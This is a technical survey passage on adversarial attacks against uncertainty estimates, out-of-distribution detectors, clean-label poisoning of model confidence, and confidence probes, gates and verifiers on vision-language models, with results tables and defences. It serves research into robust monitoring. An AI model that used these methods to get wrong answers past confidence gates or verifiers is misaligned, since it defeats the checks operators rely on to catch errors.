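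Kopetzki and colleagues then attacked the uncertainty estimates directly. They altered unfamiliar images, photographs of house numbers, to lower their differential entropy so that they would pass as familiar. At a radius of 0.5, the detection score fell from 81.8 to 23.3 for PostNet, from 82.8 to 20.8 for DDNet, from 54.4 to 19.5 for PriorNet, and from 80.3 to 34.6 for EvNet. Chance is probably about 28, because the lowest score in the results, 15.4, is exactly what a fully inverted ranking would give if the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images counted as positives against 26,032 house numbers. If so, PostNet, DDNet and PriorNet scored worse than chance. Raising the entropy of familiar images did similar damage.

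On a table of electric-motor measurements, PostNet's score against attacks on unfamiliar inputs fell from 74.5 to 32.1 at a radius of 0.5, then rose to 99.4 at a radius of 4. An attacker allowed a radius of 4 may also use any change that worked at 0.5, so the true vulnerability cannot shrink as the radius grows. The rise must therefore come from the attack failing to find those changes, although Kopetzki and colleagues suggest that PostNet's density estimates work better on tabular data. The published version, Kopetzki, Charpentier and colleagues (2021), keeps the general conclusion that these uncertainty estimates are not robust for spotting wrong labels, attacked inputs or unfamiliar data.

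More recent results on evidential models, the family that includes EvNet, depend on the training and the attack. *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* (2025) ran FGSM on a CIFAR-100 model and measured its vacuity, a doubt score that is high when total evidence is low. Vacuity stayed low as the attack grew stronger unless training had penalised evidence for wrong classes. Boughdiri and colleagues' system also uses an evidential classifier, whose entropy rose on attacked images, but only under attacks fixed in advance.

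The choice of rejection score matters too. In *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026) note that evidential classifiers can make overconfident errors under attack. They reject inputs by the entropy of the average probabilities αₖ / α₀. That score is the same for α = (9, 1) and α = (90, 10), so a gate that uses it cannot tell a prediction with little evidence from one with ten times as much.

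## Making unfamiliar inputs look familiar to out-of-distribution detectors

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector is meant to flag inputs that belong to none of the known classes. It scores each input and rejects those that fall on the unfamiliar side of a threshold. Researchers often set the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of familiar inputs, then count how many unfamiliar ones it also accepts. Ledda and colleagues used dropout and ensembles to detect OOD inputs in their mixed CIFAR tests, but other scores were designed for this task.

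### Four scores and what raises them

The simplest detector uses the maximum softmax probability (MSP), the ordinary confidence score. To get an unfamiliar input past it, an attacker has to make one logit, no matter which, much larger than the others.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks*, describe a refinement called ODIN. It divides the logits by a temperature T before applying softmax:

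S(x) = exp(z_max / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

They set T to 1,000. With K classes and a temperature that high, S is very close to 1/K + (z_max − average logit) / (K·T), so the ranking depends on how far the top logit stands above the average one. Before scoring, ODIN also moves the input slightly in the direction that raises S:

x̃ = x + η · sign(∇ₓ ln S(x))

In ODIN, an out-of-distribution detection method, the defender changes each image slightly before scoring it, using one step of the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) to raise the classifier's confidence. The theory is that familiar images gain more confidence from this step than unfamiliar ones, which makes the two easier to tell apart. On CIFAR-10, the step size was 0.0014 on a pixel scale of 0 to 1, or about a third of one brightness level in an 8-bit image.

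The energy score is −ln Σₖ exp(zₖ), and a lower energy means a more familiar input. Unlike softmax, it depends on the size of the logits as well as the gaps between them. Logits of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1 have a top probability of 0.66 and an energy of −2.42. Subtracting 3 from each logit leaves the top probability at 0.66 but raises the energy to 0.58. An attacker who raises confidence only by lowering the other logits would therefore not get past an energy detector. Raising the top logit works against MSP, ODIN and energy at once.

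The Mahalanobis detector, one of the attack filters that Obadinma and colleagues tested, ignores the logits. It scales the distance between an input's internal features f(x) and the nearest class average μ_c by how much the training features vary in each direction (the covariance matrix Σ):

distance(x) = min over classes c of (f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c)

The Mahalanobis detector measures how far an input's features are from the nearest class average, dividing the squared distance in each direction by the variance in that direction. Two units of distance therefore add 1 to the total where the variance is 4, and 16 where it is 0.25. The full version combines the distances from several layers with learned weights. The attacker has to pull the features towards some class average, much as in the attack on DUQ.

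### High confidence far from the training data

Some unfamiliar inputs get high confidence even without an attack. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that this almost always happens far from the training data in ReLU networks, a very common type. A ReLU unit outputs its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. The proof has four steps.

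1. As long as no unit switches on or off, the network is a chain of linear operations, and its logits are z = Vx + a for some fixed matrix V and vector a.
2. There are finitely many on-off patterns, so they divide the input space into finitely many flat-sided regions, each with its own V and a.
3. Multiply an input x by a growing number α. The point αx travels along a straight line, which can cross only finitely many borders, so beyond some value of α it stays in one region for good.
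4. In that region the logits are α·Vx + a, so each grows or shrinks at a constant rate. Unless two classes tie for the highest rate, the leader's margin grows without limit and its softmax probability approaches 1.

If a two-class network's margin in the last region is 0.3α + 0.2, its confidence is 0.62 at α = 1, 0.96 at α = 10, and 0.9999 at α = 30. Temperature scaling only delays this rise, because the margin still grows without limit after division by T. The Mahalanobis distance usually detects these inputs better, since their features also move steadily away from every class average.

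*A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) points out that pixel values are bounded, so images can't produce arbitrarily high confidence. The theorem applies more directly to measurements with no natural maximum, such as a payment amount or a sensor reading in the wrong unit. For images, Hein and colleagues trained networks to give low confidence on inputs far from the training data, including the input with the highest confidence they could find near each one, and reported little loss of accuracy.

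An optimised attack instead starts from an unfamiliar image with ordinary pixel values, which the detector may well score correctly, and searches for a small change that raises that score. A network could assign suitably low confidence to every natural photograph of a shoe and still assign high confidence to a slightly altered one.

### The first optimised attacks

Sehwag, Bhagoji and colleagues (2019), in *Better the Devil you Know*, ran such attacks on networks trained on CIFAR-10. The attacker took images from outside the ten classes, picked a class at random and ran 100 steps of PGD towards it. This raised the average confidence on these images from 0.53 to 1.00, slightly above the 0.99 for genuine CIFAR-10 images. The table gives the share of altered images that ODIN accepted, with its threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images.

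| Source of the unfamiliar images | Budget 8/255 | Budget 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 68.8% | 97.4% |
| VOC12 photographs | 74.4% | 97.4% |
| Photographs from the internet | 81.6% | 98.7% |
| Handwritten digits | 72.6% | 99.8% |
| Random noise | 0% | 4.2% |

Without an attack, ODIN detected more than 78% of the images from every source. This network's resistance to altered noise did not carry over to another architecture, where nearly all the noise images went undetected.

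A second detector, which had learned to spread its probabilities evenly over artificial unfamiliar images, let through at most 47.5%. Even with no limit on the size of the change, the attack never got close to 100%. This must reflect a failed search rather than real robustness, because an attacker with no limit could replace the whole image with a genuine CIFAR-10 photograph, which the detector accepts 95% of the time. Sehwag and colleagues suspected that the model's gradients gave the search too little information. *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (2020), which trains detectors with provable bounds on their confidence, reports a similar problem. For its digit models, a random starting point often put the image where the output was completely flat, and the attack had to be redesigned to make progress from there.

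Adversarial training protected a CIFAR-10 classifier less well against attacks that started from unfamiliar images. With a budget of 8/255, attackers reached their chosen class with 22.9% of CIFAR-10 images, 54.9% of VOC12 photographs and 87.9% of noise images. The training had covered only small changes to familiar images. Adding a "background" class and training on 5,000 ImageNet pictures, including attacked versions, cut the success rate for ImageNet pictures from 44.9% to 7.4%.

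Sehwag and colleagues also printed signs of their own design, which a traffic-sign classifier mistook for a chosen real sign 95.2% of the time. An attacker doesn't have to hide the change in this setting, because a strange sign by the road is not suspicious in itself.

Chen and colleagues studied attacks that make unfamiliar images look familiar to a detector, and attacks that do the reverse. In their example, an attacker alters a picture of a mailbox so that the detector accepts it and the classifier calls it a stop sign, or alters a real stop sign so that the detector rejects it. For the softmax-based detectors, they lowered the entropy of the output on unfamiliar images and made the output more even on familiar ones. For the Mahalanobis detector, they attacked the final combined score.

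The attack could change each pixel by at most 1/255, a single brightness level, and used ten PGD steps. The table gives the AUROC for separating familiar from unfamiliar images, before and after the attack altered both groups. Outlier exposure is a training method that uses a large collection of web images as examples of unfamiliar inputs, and ALOE is the paper's own defence.

| Detector | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Traffic signs |
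|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.92 → 0.10 | 0.72 → 0.02 | 0.98 → 0.73 |
| ODIN | 0.94 → 0.28 | 0.84 → 0.21 | 0.99 → 0.75 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.89 → 0.33 | 0.71 → 0.18 | 0.98 → 0.70 |
| Outlier exposure | 0.99 → 0.25 | 0.88 → 0.03 | 1.00 → 0.96 |
| ALOE | 0.98 → 0.91 | 0.84 → 0.61 | 1.00 → 0.99 |

After the attack, every detector except ALOE tended to rank unfamiliar images as more familiar than familiar ones on both CIFAR sets. On CIFAR-100, outlier exposure was the best undefended method before the attack and close to the worst after it, so performance on unaltered images is a poor predictor of performance under attack. The traffic-sign detectors performed much better under attack, perhaps because signs look very different from the photographs used as unfamiliar images.

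ALOE adds attacks to outlier exposure. During training, it searches for the worst small change δ to each familiar image and each web image, and minimises

average over familiar images of max_δ [ −ln F_y(x + δ) ] + λ · average over web images of max_δ [ CE(F(x + δ), even spread) ]

where F is the softmax output, y the correct label and λ = 0.5. The first part keeps familiar images correctly labelled under attack, and the second keeps the network unsure about unfamiliar ones.

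An attacker may not need gradients. *ATOM* (2020) describes a black-box attack in which the attacker uses common corruptions to make 75 versions of an unfamiliar image, then submits the one that the detector scores as most familiar.

### Larger models and CLIP

By 2022, large pretrained models had greatly improved OOD detection on natural images. *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (Fort, 2022) tested a large Vision Transformer fine-tuned on CIFAR-100, with CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar set. The two datasets look alike and differ only in what their images show. Using the Mahalanobis distance, the model separated them with an AUROC of 0.980, above a human benchmark of about 0.96.

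Fort also tested a detector based on CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a piece of text. The operator lists the names of the familiar classes and the names of the unfamiliar ones, and the score is

best match with a familiar name − best match with an unfamiliar name

No training on the familiar images is necessary. The attacker only has to make the picture match a name on the first list better than every name on the second.

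Fort altered 128 CIFAR-10 images with up to 30 small gradient-sign steps and left the CIFAR-100 images unchanged. The relative Mahalanobis distance in the table subtracts the distance to the average of all the training data, regardless of class.

| Score | AUROC, no attack | AUROC at 1/255 |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.943 | 0.275 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.980 | 0.413 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 0.971 | 0.718 |
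| CLIP | 0.947 | below 0.10 |

Averaging the scores of two slightly different transformers raised the AUROC under attack to 0.786 with the relative distance, compared with 0.698 and 0.685 for the individual models. Fort recommended using ensembles and the relative distance together. But the relative distance lost most of its advantage on a task that should have been easier, telling CIFAR-100 from photographs of house numbers. Very different images were, if anything, slightly easier to disguise than similar ones. The attack lowered the AUROC from 0.972 to 0.432 with the relative distance and from 0.994 to 0.345 with the ordinary distance.

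Image size made a bigger difference than any choice of score. CIFAR images are 32 pixels wide, and the transformer enlarges them to 384. When the attack could edit only the small image, the Mahalanobis AUROC fell only to 0.931, compared with 0.413 when it could edit the enlarged one. The enlarged version has 144 times as many pixels, and many tiny changes add up, as in the linear example of Goodfellow and colleagues. An operator who accepts high-resolution uploads should therefore expect results closer to 0.413.

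The attacks and models date from 2022, and the tests used only 128 images and one step size, so the ranking of the scores is less certain than the general result.

### Attacking the detector, not only the classifier

When Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2022) retested several defences in *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!*, the defences no longer seemed to solve the problem. They found two kinds of error in the earlier evaluations. ALOE had been tested with a perturbation budget of only 1/255. OSAD, which adds denoising layers and extra training tasks to adversarial training, had been tested with attacks on the classifier instead of the detector.

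Attacking the classifier instead of the detector can make the detector seem more robust than it is. Attacks on the classifier are designed to change a familiar image's label, and the wrong label often comes with high confidence, which leaves the image looking familiar. To fool the detector, an attack must make the image look unfamiliar, whatever its label. When Azizmalayeri and colleagues attacked OSAD's classifier, accuracy fell to 41.9% but the detector kept an AUROC of 0.813. When they attacked the detector, accuracy was 77.7% and the AUROC was 0.544, little better than chance.

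They then ran PGD end to end, through the network and the detection score together, at a budget of 8/255. The familiar images came from CIFAR-10 and the unfamiliar ones from eight other datasets. ATD, in the last row, is their own defence.

| Detector (AUROC) | No attack | Familiar images altered | Unfamiliar images altered | Both altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision Transformer, MSP | 0.975 | 0.448 | 0.172 | 0.002 |
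| Vision Transformer, Mahalanobis | 0.995 | 0.136 | 0.495 | 0.000 |
| *ATOM* | 0.983 | 0.156 | 0.447 | 0.067 |
| ALOE, MSP | 0.843 | 0.664 | 0.538 | 0.287 |
| ATD | 0.943 | 0.837 | 0.862 | 0.693 |

Azizmalayeri and colleagues retrained ALOE with a larger budget of 8/255, but it still dropped well below chance when they altered both groups, so its small training budget doesn't fully explain its failure. The best of the other earlier methods, an adversarially trained classifier with a different score, reached 0.415.

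Papers usually emphasise the last column, but it is the least realistic for most attackers. Altering both groups roughly doubles the budget, as Azizmalayeri and colleagues note, and someone who wants to get a forged document accepted cannot alter other people's genuine ones. The column for altered unfamiliar images is more relevant to that attacker. There, the transformer with the Mahalanobis distance does about as well as a coin toss, which is still bad but not the total reversal that 0.000 suggests.

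ATD has three parts: an adversarially trained network that turns each image into features, a discriminator that classifies those features as familiar or unfamiliar, and a generator that produces unfamiliar features to fool the discriminator. Training also uses food photographs as real unfamiliar images. The method attacks the familiar images and the food photographs during training, but not the generator's output, which is already designed to deceive. The adversarially trained feature network matters most. Replacing it with an ordinary one reduced the AUROC from 0.693 to 0.029 when both familiar and unfamiliar images were altered.

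The developers' small two-dimensional example shows why it is hard to protect both familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Attacking familiar points during training widens the region the detector accepts around them, which protects them from rejection, but attacking unfamiliar points shrinks that region. Where the two groups lie close together, protecting one better makes the other more vulnerable.

ATD was a large improvement in 2022, but an AUROC of 0.862 is still weak protection when a detector decides which inputs to accept. If the scores for familiar and altered unfamiliar images followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold that accepted 95% of the familiar images would also accept about 54% of the altered unfamiliar ones. On CIFAR-100, the AUROC for altered unfamiliar images was lower, at 0.739. ATD's evaluation used 100 PGD steps, compared with ten for most of the other methods, and attacks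 built on seven other detectors barely affected it. These results make it less likely that ATD only appeared robust because its gradients were hard to follow.

### Images that people can no longer recognise

All of these attacks limit the size of the change. Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, sets a minimum instead. The altered image x′ must be at least a distance ε_l from the original x, and the model must still give the original label y:

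distance(x, x′) > ε_l and label(x′) = y

The attack repeatedly changes an image to lower the loss for its original label. If the image comes closer to the original than a minimum distance, the attack moves it back out to that distance. On CIFAR-10, the images became coloured noise, but a ResNet-18 still gave them their original labels with a confidence of about 1.0.

Five volunteers recognised 85% of the original images but only 8% at the largest distance, where they chose "cannot tell" in 83% of just 12 judgements. A second network with a different architecture still gave the original label to 48.5% of the images, so they retained some trace of the object that another network could detect.

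Borji set each detector's threshold to flag 5% of clean images. MSP and energy flagged none of the altered ones, and the ECE was almost zero. Both results should be expected, because the attack maximises the probability of the original label and the evaluation counts that label as correct. It is debatable whether any label is correct for a picture that nobody can recognise, but a monitoring system that kept the original labels would still report perfect accuracy and calibration.

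The Mahalanobis detector flagged all of them, more than the 70% it managed on real photographs of house numbers. Borji then added the distance to the attacker's objective:

minimise CE(f(x′), y) + λ · distance of the features from the nearest class

| λ | Original label kept | Flagged by Mahalanobis | Flagged by MSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| 0.001 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.02 | 99% | 0% | 7% |
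| 0.05 | 77% | 0% | 34% |
| 1 | 11% | 0% | 1% |

A very small weight was enough to evade the detector completely, and the images stayed just as far from the originals. The same images also evaded a second Mahalanobis detector fitted on different data, so the attacker needs to know the type of detector but not its exact parameters.

Adding the detector to the objective lost the attacker many successful attacks in Kalita and Singh's experiments, but none here. This is probably because the attacker here never has to change the label, and so can keep the prediction while moving the features towards the predicted class.

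The detector's initial success also depended on the model. On a small Vision Transformer, it caught only 43% to 50% of the images before any adaptation. Adversarial training didn't help either. A network that kept 45% accuracy under ordinary PGD still gave the original label to every unrecognisable image. However, the attack transfers poorly between models on realistic images, so an attacker without access to the model would struggle with them. A second model kept the original label for about 97% of altered digits, but only 36% of altered CIFAR-10 images and 10% of altered ImageNet photographs.

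One response is to check more layers of the network. Capelli, de Souza Rosa and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Layer Confidence Scoring for Detection of Out-of-Distribution Samples*, compress the activity in many layers, sort it into clusters, and compare the result with the typical pattern for the predicted class. They report better detection of unfamiliar, attacked and misclassified inputs than earlier methods on two image networks. But the compression and clustering are smooth functions of the input, so an attacker could add them to the attack's objective too. Borji's attack evaded Mahalanobis detectors at two layers at once without changing any label. Checks at many layers may be harder to evade than checks at two, but only an attack on the complete score can test this.

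### Planting the confidence during training

An attacker who can contribute training data doesn't have to alter the final input. In *Manipulating Out-Domain Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Neural Networks via Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning*, Zeng, Yue and colleagues (2023) choose an unfamiliar input in advance and add poisoned examples to the training set. The trained model is then falsely confident on and around that input, which it would otherwise have rejected. The poisoned examples keep their correct labels, so a person who checks the labels finds nothing wrong.

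Other clean-label attacks suggest how this can work. The attacker slightly alters genuine examples of one class so that their internal features resemble those of the chosen input, and training on them makes the network confident about inputs with similar features. Zeng and colleagues tested their attack on image datasets and a COVID-19 misinformation detector, and found that leading uncertainty estimators were easy to corrupt.

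The attack leaves the model's general performance intact, so an operator who measures accuracy, or AUROC on a standard set of unfamiliar images, would probably see normal results. Filters for altered inputs don't help either, because the attacker doesn't alter the target input. The attacker does have to pick the target before training and get examples into the training data. This rules out many opportunists, but a regular contributor to a model that retrains on user submissions could still do it.

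## Confidence attacks on language and vision-language models

An image classifier assigns a probability to every class on a fixed list, but a language model has no list of possible answers. Its softmax gives probabilities only for the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. An operator who wants a confidence score for a whole answer has to choose another way to compute it, and that choice determines what an attacker has to change.

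### Where the score comes from

*Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2025) compares 19 uncertainty scores for language models. These scores cover the first four rows of this table.

| Source | How it gives a score |
|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Average the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens |
| Hidden states | Train a probe, a small classifier that reads the network's internal activations, to predict whether the answer is right |
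| Stated confidence | Ask the model for a number, such as 80% |
| Agreement | Sample several answers to the same question and measure how similar they are |
| Verifier | Give the question and the answer to a second model and ask whether the answer is right |

An answer of two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4 has an average log-probability of −0.51, equivalent to a probability of 0.6 per token. Confidence measures based on token probabilities or hidden states require access to the model's internals, or at least its probabilities. Measures based on stated confidence or agreement require only the model's text, so they also work with models that an operator rents from another company.

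Even without an attacker, thresholds on these scores can catch a very different share of wrong answers than intended. Bakman and colleagues set each threshold to catch a target share of wrong answers on one set of questions, then measured how far it missed that target on new questions. For Llama-3-8B's stated confidence on trivia questions, the average gap was 17 percentage points when the threshold was also set on trivia and 28 points when it was set on maths problems. For semantic entropy, which groups sampled answers by meaning and measures how widely they spread, the gaps were 3.5 and 7.3 points, respectively.

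### Reversing the ranking while the answer stays the same

*Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, by Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues, reports the most thorough attack so far on this kind of confidence. The attack targets models that answer a question about a picture. The attacker can see the model's parameters but can change only the picture, by at most 8/255 per pixel. As ACE does for image classifiers, the attack lowers confidence in right answers and raises it in wrong ones, but it has to preserve a whole written answer instead of one label.

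For each picture, they took 15 PGD steps in the harmful direction and kept the best version in which every token of the original answer still led its nearest competitor by at least 1 logit. They saved that version as an 8-bit image, had the model answer again, and discarded the item if the new answer differed by a single byte, which removed only 41 of 12,000 items. If the search found no harmful change that preserved the answer, they kept the item at its original score, which makes the attack look slightly weaker than it was.

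The four models, InternVL3.5, Molmo2, LLaVA-OneVision and Gemma-3, have between 2 and 12 billion parameters. The questions came from the benchmarks GQA and VQAv2, which have open-ended answers, and POPE, which has yes-or-no answers. Each combination of model and benchmark had 500 right and 500 wrong answers.

Khanmohammadi and colleagues attacked seven confidence scores, which they call readouts. One is the token probability of the answer. P(IK) and SAPLMA are probes that read the model's hidden state, P(IK) at the end of the prompt and SAPLMA at the end of the answer. CCPS measures how stable the answer is when the hidden states are disturbed, and CCPS-D is a version with gradients that an attacker can follow. FULL combines the individual readouts, and COUPLED is a probe tied to the internal directions that decide the answer.

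Each cell in the next table gives the AUROC without an attack, under an attacker who knows which answers are right, and under an attacker who doesn't. The first two values are medians over all seven readouts, and the third is a median over the two probes.

| Model | GQA | VQAv2 | POPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5 (2B) | 0.80 / 0.02 / 0.29 | 0.72 / 0.02 / 0.39 | 0.78 / 0.00 / 0.31 |
| Molmo2 (4B) | 0.78 / 0.01 / 0.35 | 0.79 / 0.04 / 0.37 | 0.80 / 0.00 / 0.29 |
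| LLaVA-OneVision (7B) | 0.83 / 0.01 / 0.33 | 0.76 / 0.02 / 0.35 | 0.75 / 0.00 / 0.30 |
| Gemma-3 (12B) | 0.75 / 0.06 / 0.43 | 0.77 / 0.09 / 0.44 | 0.73 / 0.01 / 0.36 |

An attacker who knew the right answers lowered the medians, which had ranged from 0.72 to 0.83, to 0.09 or less in every case. Of the 84 combinations of readout, model and benchmark, 83 ended below chance.

An attacker who doesn't know the right answers can use the model's own confidence as a guide, lowering it on confident answers and raising it on doubtful ones. Khanmohammadi and colleagues tested this version only on P(IK) and SAPLMA, because only those two had separate clean data for deciding which scores counted as high. All 24 AUROCs were below chance, between 0.26 and 0.46. The effect is smaller than when the attacker knows the right answers, which makes sense because when the model is confidently wrong, this attacker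 lowers the confidence of a wrong answer and sends it to review. A better confidence score gives the attacker a better guide, since exactly reversing its ranking turns an AUROC of 0.81 into 0.19. As with ACE, not knowing the right answers mainly limits attackers who tamper with other people's pictures.

### Same-answer and cross-answer pairs

AUROC compares every right answer with every wrong one. Khanmohammadi and colleagues split these pairs into those in which the two answers are the same text, such as "yes" and "yes" to different questions, and those in which they differ. If w is the share of pairs with the same text, then

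AUROC = w · AUROC(same) + (1 − w) · AUROC(cross)

Suppose a model answers four yes-or-no questions, two of them correctly.

| Answer | Before the attack | After a weak attack | After a stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| "yes", right | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| "no", right | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| "yes", wrong | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| "no", wrong | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

There are four pairs of a right and a wrong answer. In two of them, both answers have the same text, so w = 0.5. Before the attack, the right answer ranks above the wrong one in every pair, so the AUROC is 1. After the weak attack, the right "yes" still ranks above the wrong "yes" and the right "no" above the wrong "no", so the same-answer part is 1. But the right "no" now ranks below the wrong "yes", so the cross-answer part is 0.5 and the AUROC is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. The stronger attack also puts the right "yes" below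 the wrong "yes", which lowers the same-answer part to 0.5 and the AUROC to 0.5.

The formula is an arithmetic identity, so it holds for any set of scores, attacked or not. It is useful because it separates the information in the answer text from any other information a score contains. The text alone may account for some of a score's ability to predict correctness if, for instance, a model's "no" is right more often than its "yes". An attack that keeps the text unchanged cannot affect that information, so a readout that used nothing else would be immune. AUROC on same-answer pairs measures the information a readout uses beyond the text. Without an attack, the average AUROC on these pairs was between 0.70 and 0.81, depending on the readout, so all seven readouts used such information, and the attack removed nearly all of it.

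Only 3% to 7% of pairs on GQA and VQAv2 share an answer, so the collapse on those datasets comes almost entirely from cross-answer pairs. On POPE, about half of the pairs share an answer for three of the models. The only result above chance was an AUROC of 0.520 on POPE, with the COUPLED readout on Molmo2. Same-answer pairs, which made up 52.5% of the total, had an AUROC of 0.567, and cross-answer pairs had 0.467. The attack couldn't move this model's scores enough to make most same-answer pairs overlap. Still, this is weak evidence that the readout withstood the attack, because the confidence interval of 0.483 to 0.557 includes chance and the AUROC was only 0.671 before the attack.

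### How much an unchanged answer still allows

Keeping the text fixed still leaves room for token probabilities to change. The model writes whichever token has the highest probability, so a token whose probability drops from 0.95 to 0.40 still appears as long as every alternative has less. In these experiments, the attack shifted the chosen token's lead by 1.6 to 7.2 logits on average, depending on the model and benchmark. When confidence is read from token probabilities, the attack consists of this shift, so the score can be expected to move even when the words stay the same.

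For the probes it is less obvious, so Khanmohammadi and colleagues repeated the attack with an added limit on how far the next-token probabilities could move at each position of the answer. They measured the movement by Kullback-Leibler divergence, in nats. For each case they calculated how much of the original damage remained:

surviving share = (AUROC clean − AUROC with the limit) / (AUROC clean − AUROC without it)

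With SAPLMA, InternVL3.5 and GQA, the AUROC was 0.810 on clean images, 0.017 under the unrestricted attack and 0.430 under an attack limited to 0.2 nats. The limited attack therefore kept 48% of the drop in AUROC (0.380 / 0.793). Across all twelve combinations, it kept an average of 62% of the drop for SAPLMA, whose AUROC was always below chance, and 69% for P(IK). A tighter limit of 0.05 nats kept 36% of the drop for SAPLMA, and its AUROC stayed below chance on all three benchmarks only with Gemma-3.

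How strict a limit of 0.2 nats is depends on the model. For three of them it is loose, at 22 to 68 times the shift caused by changing pixels by one brightness level, and randomly sampled answers to the altered pictures were still noticeably different from the originals. Gemma-3 is much more sensitive. At 0.2 nats, its sampled answers differed from the originals no more than two batches of ordinary samples differ from each other, yet 83% to 93% of the damage remained. The evidence that confidence can move almost independently of the model's outward behaviour is therefore strong for Gemma-3 and moderate for the other three. The tests with these limits used only 100 to 150 pictures per combination.

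Khanmohammadi and colleagues also report that over 99% of the attack's movement in the hidden states lay outside eight directions that determine the answer. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the hidden states have 2,048 to 3,840 dimensions and eight random directions would capture only 0.2% to 0.4% of the movement. The eight answer directions captured 0.3% to 0.8%, which is more than chance.

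A more direct test was to extract the direction in which the attack moved the model's hidden states and add it to those states without changing the picture. This lowered SAPLMA's score by 0.15 to 0.51 on average, depending on the model, while a random direction of the same length had much less effect. Adding the extracted direction also lowered the score when the picture was plain grey.

### The gate under attack

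Khanmohammadi and colleagues tested how these attacks would affect a working system by building a gate that accepts or rejects answers based on the FULL readout. They set its threshold to accept 10% of wrong answers on clean pictures and kept it fixed. They then tested it on pictures from the attack on token probability, which had not targeted the gate. In the worst case, InternVL3.5 on POPE, the gate accepted 84.8% of the wrong answers it had previously rejected, and the accuracy of accepted answers fell from 74.4% to 18.2%.

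Based on those percentages, the gate originally accepted about 145 of the 500 right answers and 50 of the 500 wrong ones. Under attack, it accepted roughly 95 right answers and 430 wrong ones. Coverage rose from about 20% to more than 50%. An operator who tracked coverage would notice this increase if most traffic were under attack.

Half the answers in this test are wrong by design, which makes the gate look more useful than it would be for a model that is usually right. The researchers therefore reweighted the results to each model's natural error rate and compared the gate with accepting every answer. The gated system was less accurate in 8 of 12 combinations, and in all 12 when the attack targeted the gate. On GQA's training questions, the models were right 79% to 85% of the time, so a gate on similar questions is worse than no gate once fewer than about four in five of the answers it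 accepts are right.

This comparison is a worst case for the whole system because it assumes that the attacker alters every picture and knows which answers are right. For an attacker who wants one false answer accepted, the more useful number is the share of wrong answers that the gate would normally reject but accepts after the attack.

### Retraining the probe

Khanmohammadi and colleagues tried training the probe on attacked pictures for every model and benchmark, with four different weights on robustness. They set two conditions for success in advance. On clean pictures, the probe had to beat a score based on the answer text alone, and under attack, its AUROC had to exceed 0.55. None of the probes met both conditions.

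For Gemma-3 on POPE, the probe with the lightest robustness penalty had an AUROC of 0.865 on clean images and 0.061 under attack. A heavier penalty raised the AUROC under attack to at most 0.385 and lowered it on clean images to 0.629. The probe that came closest to performing well on both was for LLaVA-OneVision on POPE, with an AUROC of 0.755 on clean images and 0.536 under attack.

A probe reads the hidden states but cannot change them. If the attack moves the hidden states in some direction, the probe can resist the attack only by ignoring that direction, along with any useful information in it. Retraining the part of the model that turns pictures into hidden states might avoid this trade-off, but these experiments kept the model fixed.

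### A second model as verifier

Khanmohammadi and colleagues next gave the picture, question and answer to a second, independently trained model (the verifier) and asked it to judge the answer. They tested twelve pairs of answering model and verifier and gave the attacker increasing access to the verifier.

| Attacker's access to the verifier | Average AUROC of the verifier |
|---|---|
| No attack | 0.655 |
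| None, with pictures made to fool the answering model | 0.571 |
| Accept-or-reject decisions | 0.601 |
| Numerical scores | 0.480 |
| Gradients | 0.287 |

An attacker with no access to the verifier harmed it only modestly, but on the same pictures the answering model's own internal readout had an AUROC of about 0.05. With the verifier's gradients, the attacker pushed the verifier's AUROC well below chance, to an average of 0.223 in the nine pairs with exact gradients. The attack still had to leave the answering model's answer exactly the same.

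The pictures in the no-access test came from an attack that already knew which answers were right, and a limited search using only yes-or-no decisions seldom improved on that attack. The small rise from 0.571 to 0.601 therefore does not mean that queries made the attacker weaker. The search could flip about half of the verifier's decisions. On the strongest pair, the decisions that did not flip had started at an average distance of 0.335 from the threshold, compared with 0.047 for those that did. The first flip on that pair took a median of 132 queries, compared with 52 to 63 with weaker verifiers.

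These results are a reason for operators to keep the verifier's scores private and limit how often one user can query it. But this design has a disadvantage even without an attack, because the verifiers were worse at spotting wrong answers (0.655) than the internal readouts (medians between 0.72 and 0.83). A much stronger verifier might not have this disadvantage, and more of its decisions would probably be too far from the threshold to flip.

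### Long answers and other limits

All the results above concern short answers, where the attack has only a few tokens to preserve. Khanmohammadi and colleagues also tested long answers by asking three of the models to reason in writing, which gave median answer lengths of 77 to 97 tokens. Molmo2 gives longer answers without prompting. No two answers were the same, so only cross-answer pairs remained. About 3% of the attack's steps kept the answer intact.

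| Model | P(IK), clean → attacked | SAPLMA, clean → attacked |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5 | 0.67 → 0.62 | 0.67 → 0.62 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 0.70 → 0.62 | 0.62 → 0.58 |
| Molmo2 | 0.68 → 0.43 | 0.62 → 0.43 |
| Gemma-3 | 0.67 → 0.38 | 0.60 → 0.40 |

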